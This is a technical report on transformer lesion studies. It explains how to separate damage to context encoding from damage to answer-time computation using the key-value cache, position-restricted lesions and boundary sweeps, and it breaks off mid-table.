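# Transformer lesions: separating damage to reading the context from damage to computing the answer

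## Why a lesion at every position cannot tell failed reading from failed reasoning

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. Nearly all current ones are transformers, in which one stack of layers processes every word of the text with the same weights. To learn what part of a network does, researchers often borrow a method from neurology. They make a lesion, which means they deliberately remove or corrupt the part while the model runs, and look at what the model can no longer do. If accuracy on mathematics problems collapses, the natural conclusion is that the disabled part did the mathematics.

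*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports a typical case. The model Falcon-H1 combines attention (explained below) with a second mechanism for carrying information forward through the text. Removing attention from the middle third of its layers lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 0.400 to zero. The paper interprets this as a sign that middle-layer attention is "specifically critical for mathematical reasoning chains". That may be right, but attention was missing both while the model read the problem and while it solved it, and a model that could not match each number to what it described would also score zero.

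### The transformer and its cache

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each at a numbered position. At each position the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains that at the first layer this vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. By the last layer it encodes enough for the model to score every possible next token by multiplying the vector by a fixed matrix.

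Each layer makes two additions to the vector. In the notation of He, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *POP*, with $x_l$ for the vector that enters layer $l$:

$$y_l = x_l + \mathrm{Attn}(x_l, K_l, V_l), \qquad x_{l+1} = y_l + \mathrm{FFN}(y_l)$$

The second addition, from a feed-forward network, uses only the position's own vector. The first, from attention, is the only way information moves between positions. Each position computes a query, a key and a value from its current vector. The key works roughly like a label for finding the position, and the value is the content that attention copies from it. Attention compares a position's query with the keys at that position and earlier ones, then adds a mixture of their values to the position's vector, weighted by how well each key matched. Information therefore moves only forward, for example from position 5 to position 12 but not back.

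Since later text cannot change an earlier position, the model can compute each position's keys and values once and keep them in the key-value cache. *InfoFlow KV* (Teng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the two resulting stages of inference. Prefill runs the whole prompt through the model in a single pass and fills the cache. Decode then produces the output one token at a time, adding each new token's keys and values to the cache.

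Prefill and decode almost line up with reading and answering. The last position of the prompt belongs to prefill but predicts the first token of the answer, as Huang (2026) points out in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*. Huang and colleagues therefore process the last prompt token together with the decode stage, and this report does the same. The boundary is the position where the experimenter makes the cut. Computation before the boundary, which fills the cache, is context encoding. Computation from the boundary onward is answer-time computation, including whatever those positions read from the cache.

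### Kinds of lesion

The usual lesions differ in what they put in place of the normal activity:

- Zeroing overwrites a component's output with zeros.
- Mean ablation overwrites it with the component's average output over a dataset.
- Resampling overwrites it with the output that the same component gave on some other input.
- Noise adds random numbers, often to the vectors that represent the input tokens.
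- Projection removes one or more directions from the residual stream and leaves the rest: for directions $Q$ and strength $\alpha$, the vector $h$ becomes $h - \alpha QQ^{\top}h$.
- Skipping a layer passes the vector through unchanged, so that $x_{l+1} = x_l$.

These choices affect how much a lesion destroys. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) warns that zeroing typically puts a network into a state unlike any that occurred in training, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) notes that results with noise depend heavily on the noise level. Averages and resampled outputs destroy less. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), they delete the information that varies across the dataset and keep what is constant, such as generic grammar processing. So a mean taken over word problems would remove the information about which numbers a given problem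 contains but keep the information that it is a word problem.

The strength of a lesion, or its dose, depends on its size at each position and on how many layers and positions it covers. Researchers often lesion every position or nearly every one. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines zeroing as a replacement at every position after the first, and *Verbalizable Representations* projects out ten directions at each token position over a band of layers. A lesion to the weights always affects every position, because all positions use the same weights.

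### Two routes to one wrong answer

Write $c$ for the context tokens before the boundary and $q$ for the tokens from the boundary on. Following He and colleagues, the intact model first encodes the context into a cache, $Z = E(c)$, and then computes the answer from that cache and its own recent tokens:

$$\text{answer} = D(q, Z) = D(q, E(c))$$

The function needs both arguments. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, make the same point about the last token: its residual stream "is not a closed dynamical state", because other positions go on affecting the result through attention. Now apply a lesion at every position. Encoding becomes $E'$ and answering becomes $D'$, so the model returns

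$$D'(q, E'(c))$$

Two things have changed, and the experimenter has one accuracy score with which to account for them.

When a lesion covers every position, nearly all of the damaged positions are usually in the context. *Where Prefill Expert Reduction Hurts MoE Models* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested models on questions with about 1,800 prompt tokens, which the intact model answered in an average of 2.33 words. A lesion at every position of such a run would damage hundreds of context positions for each answer position. An explanation of the resulting errors should therefore consider damage to the context, although it may not matter more than damage to the answer positions, since a few of those may be very sensitive.

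A short word problem shows how the damage travels: "A shop has 48 eggs. It sells 30. How many are left? Answer:" We assume that each number is a single token. In the intact model, the layers at the position of "48" build a representation of the quantity, and each layer stores a key and a value computed from it. The next position, "eggs", can use these to record what the 48 counts. At the final colon, the model's queries match the keys of the two numbers, the values carry the quantities to that position, later layers subtract, and the model outputs 18.

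Suppose instead that a lesion corrupts only the output of layer 10 at the position of "48", making it resemble the vector the model would normally store for 43. The keys and values at that position are still correct in layers 1 to 10, because the model computes them from vectors that precede the damage, but they are wrong from layer 11 up. Any later context position that draws on them in those layers picks up the error too. At the colon, every component works normally, so the model retrieves 43 and 30, subtracts correctly, and outputs 13.

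Now leave the context alone and put the lesion at the colon. The cache holds 48 and 30, retrieval succeeds, the subtraction goes wrong, and the output could again be 13. The scorer marks the same error in both runs. (Real lesions seldom swap one number neatly for another. More often the stored vector will match no number well, and the answer position will have to work with rubbish.)

The example is invented, but there is evidence for its parts. *All for One* (2025) finds that models solve mental arithmetic at the last token, using information transferred from the other tokens. To study when that transfer happens, it replaces each token's vector in the early layers with the average vector of the same token at the same position across many inputs. This form of mean ablation keeps the processing of "48" as a number and removes everything specific to the rest of the prompt.

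An experiment by Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, shows that stored damage can alter a later, untouched computation. They asked the model Qwen3-4B for a number between 1 and 30, and it answered 17. In a second run, they raised the activation of a single neuron at the last position before the answer and switched the edit off before the model processed the first digit. Both runs produced a 1, but the normal run continued with 7 and the edited run with 5. At that point the visible text was identical and no edit was active, so the difference had to come from what the model had stored. Huang and Liu copied selected cache entries from one run to the other and traced part of the effect to those entries. This is evidence that damage persists, but not evidence of failed reading as such, because the edit was made just before the answer rather than deep in a context, and the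 task involved no arithmetic. Evidence of failed reading comes from He and colleagues, who found that skipping early layers only during context encoding reduced a model's maths scores almost to zero.

### The four conditions

The remedy is to damage the context positions and the answer positions separately. A position-restricted lesion acts only at chosen positions, so it can pair a clean cache, computed by the undamaged model, with damaged answer positions, or a damaged cache with clean answer positions. Crossing the two choices gives four conditions. The intact run, $D(q, E(c))$, has no damage. The answer-only lesion, $D'(q, E(c))$, damages only the answer positions, and the context-only lesion, $D(q, E'(c))$, damages only the context positions. The full lesion, $D'(q, E'(c))$, damages both and is the standard experiment.

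For a lesion that removes some component, the accuracy one should expect depends on what the component is for:

| Condition | Context | Answer positions | Component serves only reading | Component serves only answering | Component serves both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact run | clean | clean | high | high | high |
| Answer-only lesion | clean | damaged | high | low | low |
| Context-only lesion | damaged | clean | low | high | low |
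| Full lesion | damaged | damaged | low | low | low |

The rows for the intact run and the full lesion are the same in all three cases, so an experiment that compares only those two cannot distinguish between the cases, however many problems it uses and however large the drop. Only the two middle rows can distinguish them, and their predictions are idealised. A component might serve both stages and still show little loss in one of the middle rows if other components compensate there. The runs in the middle rows also mix clean and damaged activations. This mixture occurs neither in normal use nor under the full lesion, and it may itself do some harm.

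Researchers already run parts of this design, often for other purposes. Wang and colleagues worked with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many small sub-networks. They cut the number of sub-networks for prompt tokens but always kept the full number for generated ones. This is close to a context-only lesion, but in their uniform setting the reduction also reached the last prompt position and so affected the first answer token. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) instead builds the cache without any intervention and starts to intervene at the final prompt token, to change how the model uses the prompt without changing how it encodes it. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) separately names edits at all positions, at prompt positions, and at the last prompt position only, and notes that a prompt edit can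 keep affecting the output through the cache after the edit has ended.

*SafeDepth* (2026) fills all four cells, with safety as the outcome instead of reasoning. It starts from a model that has learned to skip some of its layers, and restores the skipped layers during prefill, during decoding, or during both. If one counts the skipping as the lesion (loosely, since the model learned it), the rates of harmful responses on a set of harmful requests called WildJailbreak were:

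| Condition | Layers skipped in | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Intact run | neither stage | 7.6% |
| Answer-only lesion | decoding | 9.6% |
| Context-only lesion | prefill | 36.4% |
| Full lesion | both stages | 41.67% |

Most of the damage came from the way the model encoded the request. The full lesion alone would have revealed a safety problem but not its source. Some of the apparent safety in the answer-only condition's 9.6% may have come from refusing too much. On XSTest, which measures refusals of harmless requests, the model refused 27.6% of the time in that condition, compared with 7.2% in the intact run.

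### Why a random lesion of equal size does not help

Careful studies include a second lesion of the same size but with random content as a control. If the random lesion leaves accuracy unchanged and the targeted one destroys it, general disruption is a poor explanation for the loss. This control is valuable, but when the lesions are applied at every position, it doesn't show whether the targeted one damaged reading or reasoning.

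Kousar and Zia (2026) build such a control for image-recognition models in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. Mean ablation of a block adds a perturbation to the residual stream. Their control adds the same perturbation at the same place but shuffles its channels, which preserves its magnitude at every token while breaking its correspondence to what the block computed. In one model, MambaVision-T, real and shuffled lesions did almost the same damage, with an average difference between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points. In another, DeiT-Small, the real lesion was worse by up to 4.2 points. The control can therefore show whether the content of the lost activity mattered or whether any perturbation of that size at that place would have done similar damage.

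But the shuffled perturbation affects every token, just as the real one does. In a language model, both would damage the cache and the answer positions together. Suppose a targeted lesion lowers accuracy on word problems by 60 points and its shuffled version lowers it by 5. Then about 55 points of the drop come from losing the specific information that the targeted lesion removed. That difference doesn't show whether the model needed the information to store "48" correctly or to subtract 30 from it.

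*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports that disabling the weights that compute keys in layers 0 to 12 of a small model, Gemma-3-1B-IT, cut the average length of its responses from 27.4 to 2.9. Random lesions of matched size left it at 27.3. The key weights clearly matter more than a random set of the same size, but the result is still ambiguous. Later positions use keys to find anything in the prompt, so the lesioned model's responses might be short because it cannot produce language or because it can no longer find the question.

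Matching a lesion's size and restricting its position are separate precautions, and an experiment can take both. *DecodeShare* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared removing selected directions with removing the same number of control directions, matched for the amount of activity removed. It also applied these lesions only during decoding, expressly to separate effects on the model's decisions from effects on its processing of the prompt.

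## Deciding where the context ends and the answer begins

To split a lesion into a context part and an answer part, an experimenter has to choose a boundary, and an ordinary prompt has several possible ones. Suppose a chat model receives a passage, a question about it, and a few formatting tokens that the chat software adds, and then starts to answer. The context could end with the passage, with the question, somewhere among the formatting tokens, just before the last prompt token, or just before the first generated token. After a long passage, these places may be only a few dozen tokens apart, but moving the boundary from one to the next can turn an apparent failure of answering into an apparent failure of reading.

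### From the passage to the chat template

Placing the boundary at the end of the passage leaves only source text on the context side, but the computation there depends on the order of the prompt. Information moves only forward, so if the passage comes first, the model must encode it without the question, and later positions have to match the two. If the question comes first, the passage positions can already use it.

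Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tested how prompt order affects the accuracy of 21 models on four multiple-choice reading datasets. Average accuracy was 69.26% when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.54% when it came last, about what the models scored with no passage. When Ok and Lee blocked attention from the option tokens to the passage in the passage-first prompts, accuracy fell to 42.46%. So when the passage comes first, models seem to do much of the comparison between options and evidence at the option positions. This comparison counts as answering if the context ends with the passage, but as reading if the context also includes the question and options.

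The later of these two boundaries is closer to the ordinary meaning of "reading", since a model that misreads the question has failed to read. But the model may already have done some inference by then.

The chat template adds tokens after the question. *Lend Me Your Eyes* (2026) prints the template for Qwen3 with reasoning switched off. After the user's text, it adds a marker that ends the user's turn, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the word "assistant", an empty reasoning block and a line break. The model predicts the first word of its answer at that line break.

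Template tokens are the same in every prompt, but each can attend to everything before it, and models store information there. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last template token in three chat models. At the end of the instruction, the models' internal vectors clustered by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the template, they clustered by whether the model was going to refuse. When Zhao and colleagues left out the template tokens after the instruction, Llama3-Instruct-8B refused 58.9% of harmful requests instead of 96.0%, and the other two models' refusal rates fell by about 15 and 17 percentage points. So something that looks like a decision can form after the instruction ends but before the model generates its first token.

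### Why the last prompt token belongs to the answer

Software that serves language models usually puts the boundary after the whole prompt. In *SlimWise*, for example, Park, Jeun and colleagues (2026) process the prompt with a full model, then generate the answer with a pruned one, using the full model's cache.

This boundary suits engineers, but it is awkward for a lesion study because the last prompt position also predicts the first answer token. In the word problem about the 48 eggs, the prompt ends in "Answer:" and the model outputs 18 as a single token. If the lesion starts at the first generated token, the model has already produced 18. An answer-only lesion would then leave one-token answers unchanged at any dose, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the lesioned component plays no part in answering.

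The same fact also matters in the design of new architectures. *Decode-Branch Transformers* (Liu, Wang and Zhao, 2026) adds a path of computation that helps only with predicting the output. This path is off for most of the prompt and switches on at the final prompt position.

He and colleagues measured how much the placement of the boundary between context and answer matters. Their method, Prefill-Only Pruning, skips the last third of the layers at context positions and runs the full model from the last prompt token onward. They tested it in Qwen3-VL-8B on GSM8K and on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. Then they moved the boundary by one token, so that the last prompt token skipped those layers too.

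| Where the model skips the last third of its layers | GSM8K | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 81.50 | 65.49 |
| At every prompt token except the last | 80.21 | 63.13 |
| At every prompt token | 77.33 | 11.45 |

On HotpotQA, damaging every prompt token except the last lowered the score by 2.36 points, and damaging the last token as well lowered it by a further 51.68. An experimenter who counted the whole prompt as context would attribute the full 54-point loss to a failure to read the context, but would attribute only about two points to it if the context ended one token earlier.

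GSM8K probably lost so little from the same change because the first token determines less of the answer than it does in HotpotQA. He and colleagues say that a poor first token lets errors build up through the rest of the output, but that alone would predict trouble on both tasks, because the model wrote free-form answers to both and always chose the most likely next token. A HotpotQA answer is often a name or a date, so the first token may settle it. A GSM8K solution tends to open with a stock phrase, and the arithmetic comes later, at positions that run every layer and can attend to the problem again. The scoring may also help, since a rule that extracts the final number ignores a clumsy opening.

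He and colleagues did not test this explanation. One test would be to supply the correct first token and check whether HotpotQA accuracy recovers. The scores also don't show whether the model's answers were wrong or just badly phrased, which is important in the next experiment.

### Locating the damage token by token

Wang and colleagues mapped the sensitive positions in much finer detail. Their main model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 128 sub-networks, called experts, in each mixture-of-experts layer and uses 8 per token. For chosen prompt tokens, they kept only the 4 or 2 experts that the model weighted most heavily. This method lets the experimenter vary the lesion's severity and limit it to a single token.

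The main task was again HotpotQA. Each prompt held an instruction to give only the short answer, two worked examples, ten paragraphs and the question. The score was F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of the output's words that belong to the reference answer, with recall $R$, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the output:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

One question was which county Tysons Galleria is in. The intact model wrote "Fairfax County", while the model with half its experts wrote a full sentence placing Tysons Galleria in Fairfax County, Virginia. Both answers are correct. If the reference is "Fairfax County", the intact model's answer gets an F1 of 1. The full sentence also has perfect recall, but only two of its eight words match the reference, so its precision is 0.25 and its F1 is 0.4.

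This was typical. With 4 experts at every prompt token, recall fell by 1.09 points and precision by 4.87. Most of the loss came from longer answers, and only a little from changes in their content. At 2 experts, the two kinds of loss came from damage in different places. Damaging only the last eight prompt tokens lowered precision by 10.31 points and recall by 0.53, and doubled the length of the answers. Damaging everything except those eight tokens did not change the length but lowered recall by 4.78 points and precision by 6.09.

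Formatting errors can look like failed reasoning in mathematics too. On GSM8K, limiting every prompt token to 2 experts lowered the score by 14.09 points, and only 84.1% of the outputs still ended with the marker that the prompt asked for. That share was 97.7% when the last two prompt tokens kept all their experts.

The location of the loss varied between models. The next table shows the change in score when each model runs half its experts at every prompt token except the ones named. For Qwen1.5-MoE, the score is how often the output contains the right answer, because the lesion shortened the model's answers, which raised F1 even though fewer of them contained the right answer.

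| Prompt tokens left intact | Qwen3-30B-A3B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | OLMoE-1B-7B | Qwen1.5-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.34 | −8.87 | −5.11 | −4.50 |
| Last 2 | −1.01 | −9.05 | −4.44 | −1.15 |
| Last 32 | +0.70 | −11.02 | −3.19 | −1.70 |
| First 32 and last 32 | −0.41 | +0.95 | −0.94 | +0.05 |

Each figure comes from 2,000 questions and is uncertain by roughly one or two points either way. In Qwen3, sparing the last two tokens removed most of the loss. In a companion run, the full lesion lowered the score by 3.38 points. Sparing eight tokens at the start still left a loss of 2.78 points, and sparing eight at random positions left a loss of 3.27. The sensitivity isn't specific to the chat template. A base model (one without chat training), given a prompt that ended in "Answer:", still lost 5.69 points when the last two tokens were cut to 2 experts.

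DeepSeek-V2-Lite was instead sensitive to damage at the start of the prompt. Damaging the first 20 tokens lowered its score by 9.45 points, as much as damaging the whole prompt, although damaging only the first token had no effect. Most of those 20 tokens are the instruction to answer briefly. In a separate run of 400 questions, the full lesion lowered the score by 6.79 points. Sparing the first 8 tokens recovered 3.80 of those points, and sparing the first 32 recovered all of them. When Wang and colleagues put unrelated text before the instruction, or moved the instruction to between the documents, they could no longer detect a loss. The cause may therefore be the instruction, the start of the prompt, or the combination of the two.

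Placing the boundary near the end of the prompt would put DeepSeek's whole loss on the context side. That would be correct about position, but the loss would have little to do with the documents.

### Two tokens that back each other up

Wang and colleagues also lesioned Qwen3's final tokens separately, with 2 experts and 500 questions. Lesioning only the last token lowered F1 by 0.14 points, and lesioning only the second-to-last lowered it by 1.40. Lesioning both lowered it by 8.07, about as much as lesioning the last eight (8.02). Apparently either token can compensate for damage to the other, so a search that damages one position at a time would have missed the most sensitive place in the prompt.

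The small effect of the last token does not necessarily contradict the 52 points that He and colleagues found, because the lesions differ greatly. A token with 2 experts still passes through every layer with its attention intact, whereas a token that skips the last third of the layers loses the ones nearest to the prediction. He and colleagues also damaged the last token in addition to all the others, so the neighbouring token was too damaged to replace it.

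The second-to-last token also had the larger effect in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026). That study had models write multiple-choice questions and tried to move the correct answer from option A to option B by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the residual stream. Steering at the second-to-last prompt token moved the answer more often than steering at the last, which the paper attributes to the earlier edit having more opportunity to influence the output. The last token is important because the answer starts there, but it is not necessarily the most sensitive place for every intervention.

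Wang and colleagues tested what Qwen3's last two tokens contribute by leaving all the experts in place and blocking single paths of attention, so that certain positions could not attend to certain others. They recorded how much blocking each path raised the loss, in nats, on the intact model's own answer. A rise of $x$ nats divides a token's probability by $e^x$, so a rise of 6.21 nats divides it by about 500.

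| Token predicted | Positions that could not attend | What they could not attend to | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer token | Last two prompt tokens | Instruction | 6.21 |
| First answer token | Last two prompt tokens | Documents | 3.35 |
| First answer token | Last two prompt tokens | Question | 0.43 |
| Stop token | Answer tokens | Last two prompt tokens | 20.70 |
| Stop token | Answer tokens | Documents | 0.64 |
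| Stop token | Answer tokens | Question | 0.74 |

The stop token ends the answer. To produce it on time, the answer positions depend far more on the last two prompt tokens than on the documents or the question. Those two tokens in turn depend heavily on the instruction. This fits the form loss well, because if the two tokens carry the request for a short answer, damaging them should make the model's answers too long.

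The answer depends on the question, even though blocking the direct path between them had little effect. The information must therefore arrive by another route, probably through the template tokens in between, which could still attend to the question. The blocks are also much harsher than the lesion they are meant to explain, which raised the loss on the whole answer by only 1.42 nats. The blocks reveal routes that the intact model uses, but they do not establish how missing experts cause damage.

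The result also depends on the measure. Leaving DeepSeek's first 32 tokens intact restored F1 completely but removed only about a fifth of the increase in loss on the answer. In Qwen3, leaving the last eight tokens intact removed about half of the increase. Much of the remaining damage must lie elsewhere in the prompt, where it barely affects F1.

Wang and colleagues spared about 4% of the tokens in a wider set of realistic prompts. Qwen3 stayed within a point of its intact score when the spared tokens were the instructions, worked examples, question and template, but scored about 3 points lower when the same number were scattered through the documents. Sparing the ends of the prompt was not always enough. With a 700-token system prompt, sparing the first and last 32 tokens still left a loss of 1.55 points, mostly from errors of form.

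The tokens around the boundary fall somewhere between reading and answering. In Qwen3, they seem to hold the result of reading the part of the prompt about how to answer. A study of whether the model understood the *documents* should treat these tokens as a separate region.

### When the model writes out its reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. The model produces each token of this reasoning, then reads it as context for later tokens. For example, if a model writes "48 minus 30 is 18" and then "Answer: 18", producing the first 18 is answer-time computation. One step later that 18 is part of the context, and the position that writes the final answer may only need to copy it.

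*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) provides evidence that later steps use such stored values. When the experimenters replaced an intermediate result in the written reasoning, the final result often changed to match.

Wang and colleagues tested how a lesion's effect depends on where the prompt ends. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 generated its chain of thought using all 8 experts, and cutting the number of experts to 2 at the end of the prompt changed F1 by −0.12 (95% interval −1.23 to +1.01). They then supplied the same reasoning as part of the prompt, so that the lesion fell on the reasoning's last two tokens. This lowered F1 by 10.62 points and precision by 17.76.

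The text before the answer was the same in both runs, but "prompt" included the reasoning in one run and excluded it in the other. An experimenter who lesioned "the prompt" without checking what it included would call the model robust when the reasoning was included and fragile when it was not.

Written reasoning can also repair a weakness in the encoding. Ok and Lee found that asking for step-by-step reasoning shrank the gap between their two prompt orders from 14.72 points to 7.47. The reasoning tokens come after both the passage and the options, so the model can compare the two there, which it could not do at the option tokens.

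Damage to the context can also change how much the model reasons. Park and colleagues removed half the experts from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B either while the model processed the prompt or while it generated its output. On HumanEval+, a programming test, damage during prompt processing cut the median output from 2,300 tokens to 300, though accuracy fell only from 0.917 to 0.890. On MATH-500, a mathematics test, damage during generation raised the median from 2,400 tokens to 5,800, and accuracy fell from 0.983 to 0.971. Under a full lesion, a change in output length also changes the number of damaged answer positions, and therefore the dose.

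A lesion during the reasoning can affect the answer through the words the model writes or through the internal states it stores alongside them. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) found that a brief steering intervention at the start of the output was enough for many behaviours, and it raises the same question about steering. Replaying a fixed chain of thought, as Wang and colleagues did, helps to separate the two routes. The words cannot change, so any effect on the answer must come from the damaged states.

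### Sweeping the boundary

No single boundary suits every model and task, so it is better to vary it. With tokens numbered from 1, $N$ is the position of the last prompt token and $b$ is the first position on the answer side. Varying the boundary means running two lesions for each $b$, a context-only lesion on the positions before $b$ and an answer-only lesion on the positions from $b$ onward, then plotting the resulting accuracies, $A_{\text{ctx}}(b)$ and $A_{\text{ans}}(b)$.

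The endpoints of both curves are known in advance. At $b = 1$ there is no context to damage, so $A_{\text{ctx}}$ must equal the intact score and $A_{\text{ans}}$ the score under the full lesion. When $b$ lies beyond the last generated token, the two values swap. If a curve misses these values, the code probably has a bug. Handing a cache from one version of a model to another works at any position. Park and colleagues, for example, trained their pruned model on handovers at random points in the text.

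A workable procedure runs as follows.

1. Mark the end of the passage, the end of the question, the template tokens and the last prompt token by token number. *Lend Me Your Eyes* tokenises each part of the prompt separately, so that no token straddles two parts.
2. Run both lesions at each of these landmarks, then at every position in the template, and then between any two neighbouring landmarks whose scores differ by more than the noise.
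3. Spare the first 8 and the first 32 tokens in turn while damaging the rest of the context. Without this step, a sweep near the end of the prompt would miss a loss like DeepSeek's.
4. Damage neighbouring tokens together as well as singly, since one may cover for another.
5. Report precision, recall and output length beside the main score.
6. If the model reasons in writing, fix the text of its reasoning and continue the sweep through it.

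Moving the boundary also changes how many positions are damaged, so that number needs to be reported for each point on the curve. The maximum strength of an edit can depend heavily on which positions it covers. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), the maximum steering strength for the model Gemma was 5 when the edit covered every prompt token and 50 when it covered only the last. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) found that the same steering vector could succeed, do nothing or wreck the output on a single example, depending on which tokens it acted on. A useful control is to damage an equal number of tokens elsewhere in the prompt.

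If the curves are flat from the end of the question to the last prompt token, a single number is enough, because the choice among those boundaries hardly matters. If they jump, the number depends on where the experimenter places the boundary. The HotpotQA scores from He and colleagues are two neighbouring points on such a curve, $A_{\text{ctx}}(N) = 63.13$ and $A_{\text{ctx}}(N+1) = 11.45$. Anyone who saw only the second score would conclude that the model had failed to read the context, when the failure was at the position that produces the first word of the answer.

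## Damaging only the answer positions while keeping a clean cache

Once the boundary is chosen, the answer-only lesion $D'(q, E(c))$ is simple to run: the intact model processes everything before the boundary, and the lesioned model continues from the cache. Several systems for serving language models already work this way because generating tokens with a smaller model saves money, and much of the evidence below comes from them. Their designers remove the parts they expect to matter least, whereas researchers running a lesion study usually remove a part they suspect is important.

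### The procedure

As before, $N$ is the last prompt position and $b$ is the first position on the answer side, usually $N$ itself.

1. Run the intact model on positions 1 to $b-1$ and store the cache.
2. Make a copy of the cache to work from.
3. Switch the lesion on.
4. Process positions $b$ to $N$ from the copied cache. The output at $N$ gives the first answer token.
5. Append that token, process it with the lesion still on, and repeat until the model produces a stop token or reaches a length limit.

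Each lesion run needs its own copy of the clean cache because decoding adds entries to the cache, and a second run from the same object would start with the entries left by the first. Hybrid models store more than keys and values. The Qwen3.6 model that Park and colleagues pruned also has recurrent states, which must be saved too.

In serving systems such as *BridgeKV* (2026), the large model that fills the prompt cache also produces the first output token, so a lesion study that reuses their code has to switch to the damaged model one token earlier.

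Mean ablation at answer positions should use an average taken from comparable positions. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) ablates attention heads at the last prompt position and at every generation step, replacing each head's output with its average at the last token of clean prompts. When the paper ablates heads at all positions of ordinary text, it uses an average over ordinary text instead.

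Skipping layers can leave gaps in the cache. If the lesion skips the same layers at every answer position, the gaps are harmless, because no later position runs those layers. If it skips a layer at one token and runs it at the next, the later token needs keys and values that the model never computed. The method used to fill these gaps is part of the lesion, because it can affect performance. In *Position-Aware Depth Decay Decoding (D^3)*, Fan, Fang and colleagues (2025) found that copying the keys and values from another layer lowered Llama 2 7B's performance on a word-sorting task by about 20% compared with recalculating them. Recalculating them, as He and colleagues do, means applying the skipped layer's own key and value matrices to the vector that passes through.

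### The same lesion in one pass

When the text of the answer is fixed in advance, there is no need to generate anything. The experimenter feeds the prompt and the answer $a_1, \dots, a_T$ through the model together and applies the lesion $\Lambda$ through a mask:

$$\tilde{h}_i = h_i + m_i\,\big(\Lambda(h_i) - h_i\big), \qquad m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & i \ge b \\ 0 & i < b \end{cases}$$

The score is the log-probability of the answer, read from the outputs at positions $N$ to $N+T-1$:

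$$S = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(a_t \mid \text{prompt}, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

This matches the cached procedure because damage at position $b$ cannot affect earlier positions, so the keys and values before $b$ are the same as in the clean cache. The equivalence fails if the lesion at one position depends on activity at other positions, for example if it rescales activity by an average over the whole sequence.

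### Damage that builds up in generated tokens

In step 5, the lesioned model processes each new token and adds damaged keys and values to the cache. The context's part of the cache stays clean, but the answer's part gets worse as it grows.

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *PDTrim*, derive a bound that shows where the error can come from. Suppose damage shifts a query $q$, the keys $K$ and the values $V$ by $\Delta q$, $\Delta K$ and $\Delta V$. To first order, the error $E$ in the output of attention satisfies

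$$\|E\| \le \frac{L}{\sqrt{d}}\big(\|\Delta q\|\,\|K\| + \|q\|\,\|\Delta K\|\big)\|V\| + \|\Delta V\|$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors and $L$ is a constant of the function that turns matches into attention weights. With a clean cache, the rows of $\Delta K$ and $\Delta V$ that belong to the context are zero. At the boundary token, then, the error can come only from the query and from that token's own key and value. Each generated token adds another damaged row. The bound is only a ceiling, though, and the actual error may be far smaller if attention largely ignores the damaged rows.

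Sun, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Sparse Attention*, measured how much the damage stored in the cache matters. Their models process the prompt normally, but each generated token can read only selected blocks of the cache. In a third condition, after every 32 tokens, the model re-encodes its most recent output with full attention and overwrites the damaged cache entries. The table shows average scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

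| Model | Full attention | Restricted attention | Restricted, refreshed every 32 tokens | Average output (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-Distill 1.5B | 46.82 | 43.50 | 45.56 | 8,058 |
| R1-Qwen-Distill 7B | 60.72 | 57.72 | 60.52 | 6,127 |

Refreshing the cache recovered 62% of the loss in the smaller model and 93% in the larger. The refresh changes only the cache, not the text already generated, so that share of the loss came from damage stored in the cache. *Cannot Wait to Verify* (2026) uses a similar repair for a small model that drafts text for a larger one, reprocessing accepted tokens to stop errors from accumulating in the cache.

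An experimenter can let generated tokens write damaged entries to the cache, which measures everything that follows from lesioning the answer. Alternatively, the intact model can reprocess each token after the lesioned model has chosen it, with only the clean version kept in the cache. This measures the damage to each prediction separately, but takes a second pass per token. The first method is the natural default because the model's own recent states are part of answer-time computation, but running both shows how much of a drop in performance comes from damage accumulating in the cache.

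Fan and colleagues found that disturbing the early steps of generation hurt the result more than disturbing later ones. They attribute this to the model's greater uncertainty at the start of an answer. Early damage can also affect more later tokens, through both the generated words and the cache, and that may be enough to explain the difference.

### One-token, free-form and fixed answers

The experiment is cleanest when the answer is one token long and $b = N$. The lesion then acts at a single position, so its effects don't accumulate across positions, and the most likely token is also the generated answer. However, a misplaced boundary invalidates this version more completely than any other, which may have happened in a well-known kind of result.

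In *OverFill*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) processed the prompt with a full model and generated the output with a narrower version that was pruned from it and then retrained. They compared this setup with the full model on two multiple-choice tests, ARC and MMLU, and on GSM8K with written reasoning.

| Full model and decoder (billions of parameters) | ARC, full → narrow decoder | MMLU, full → narrow decoder | GSM8K, full → narrow decoder |
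|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 and 1.2 | 78.2 → 77.8 | 63.3 → 63.7 | 78.4 → 59.2 |
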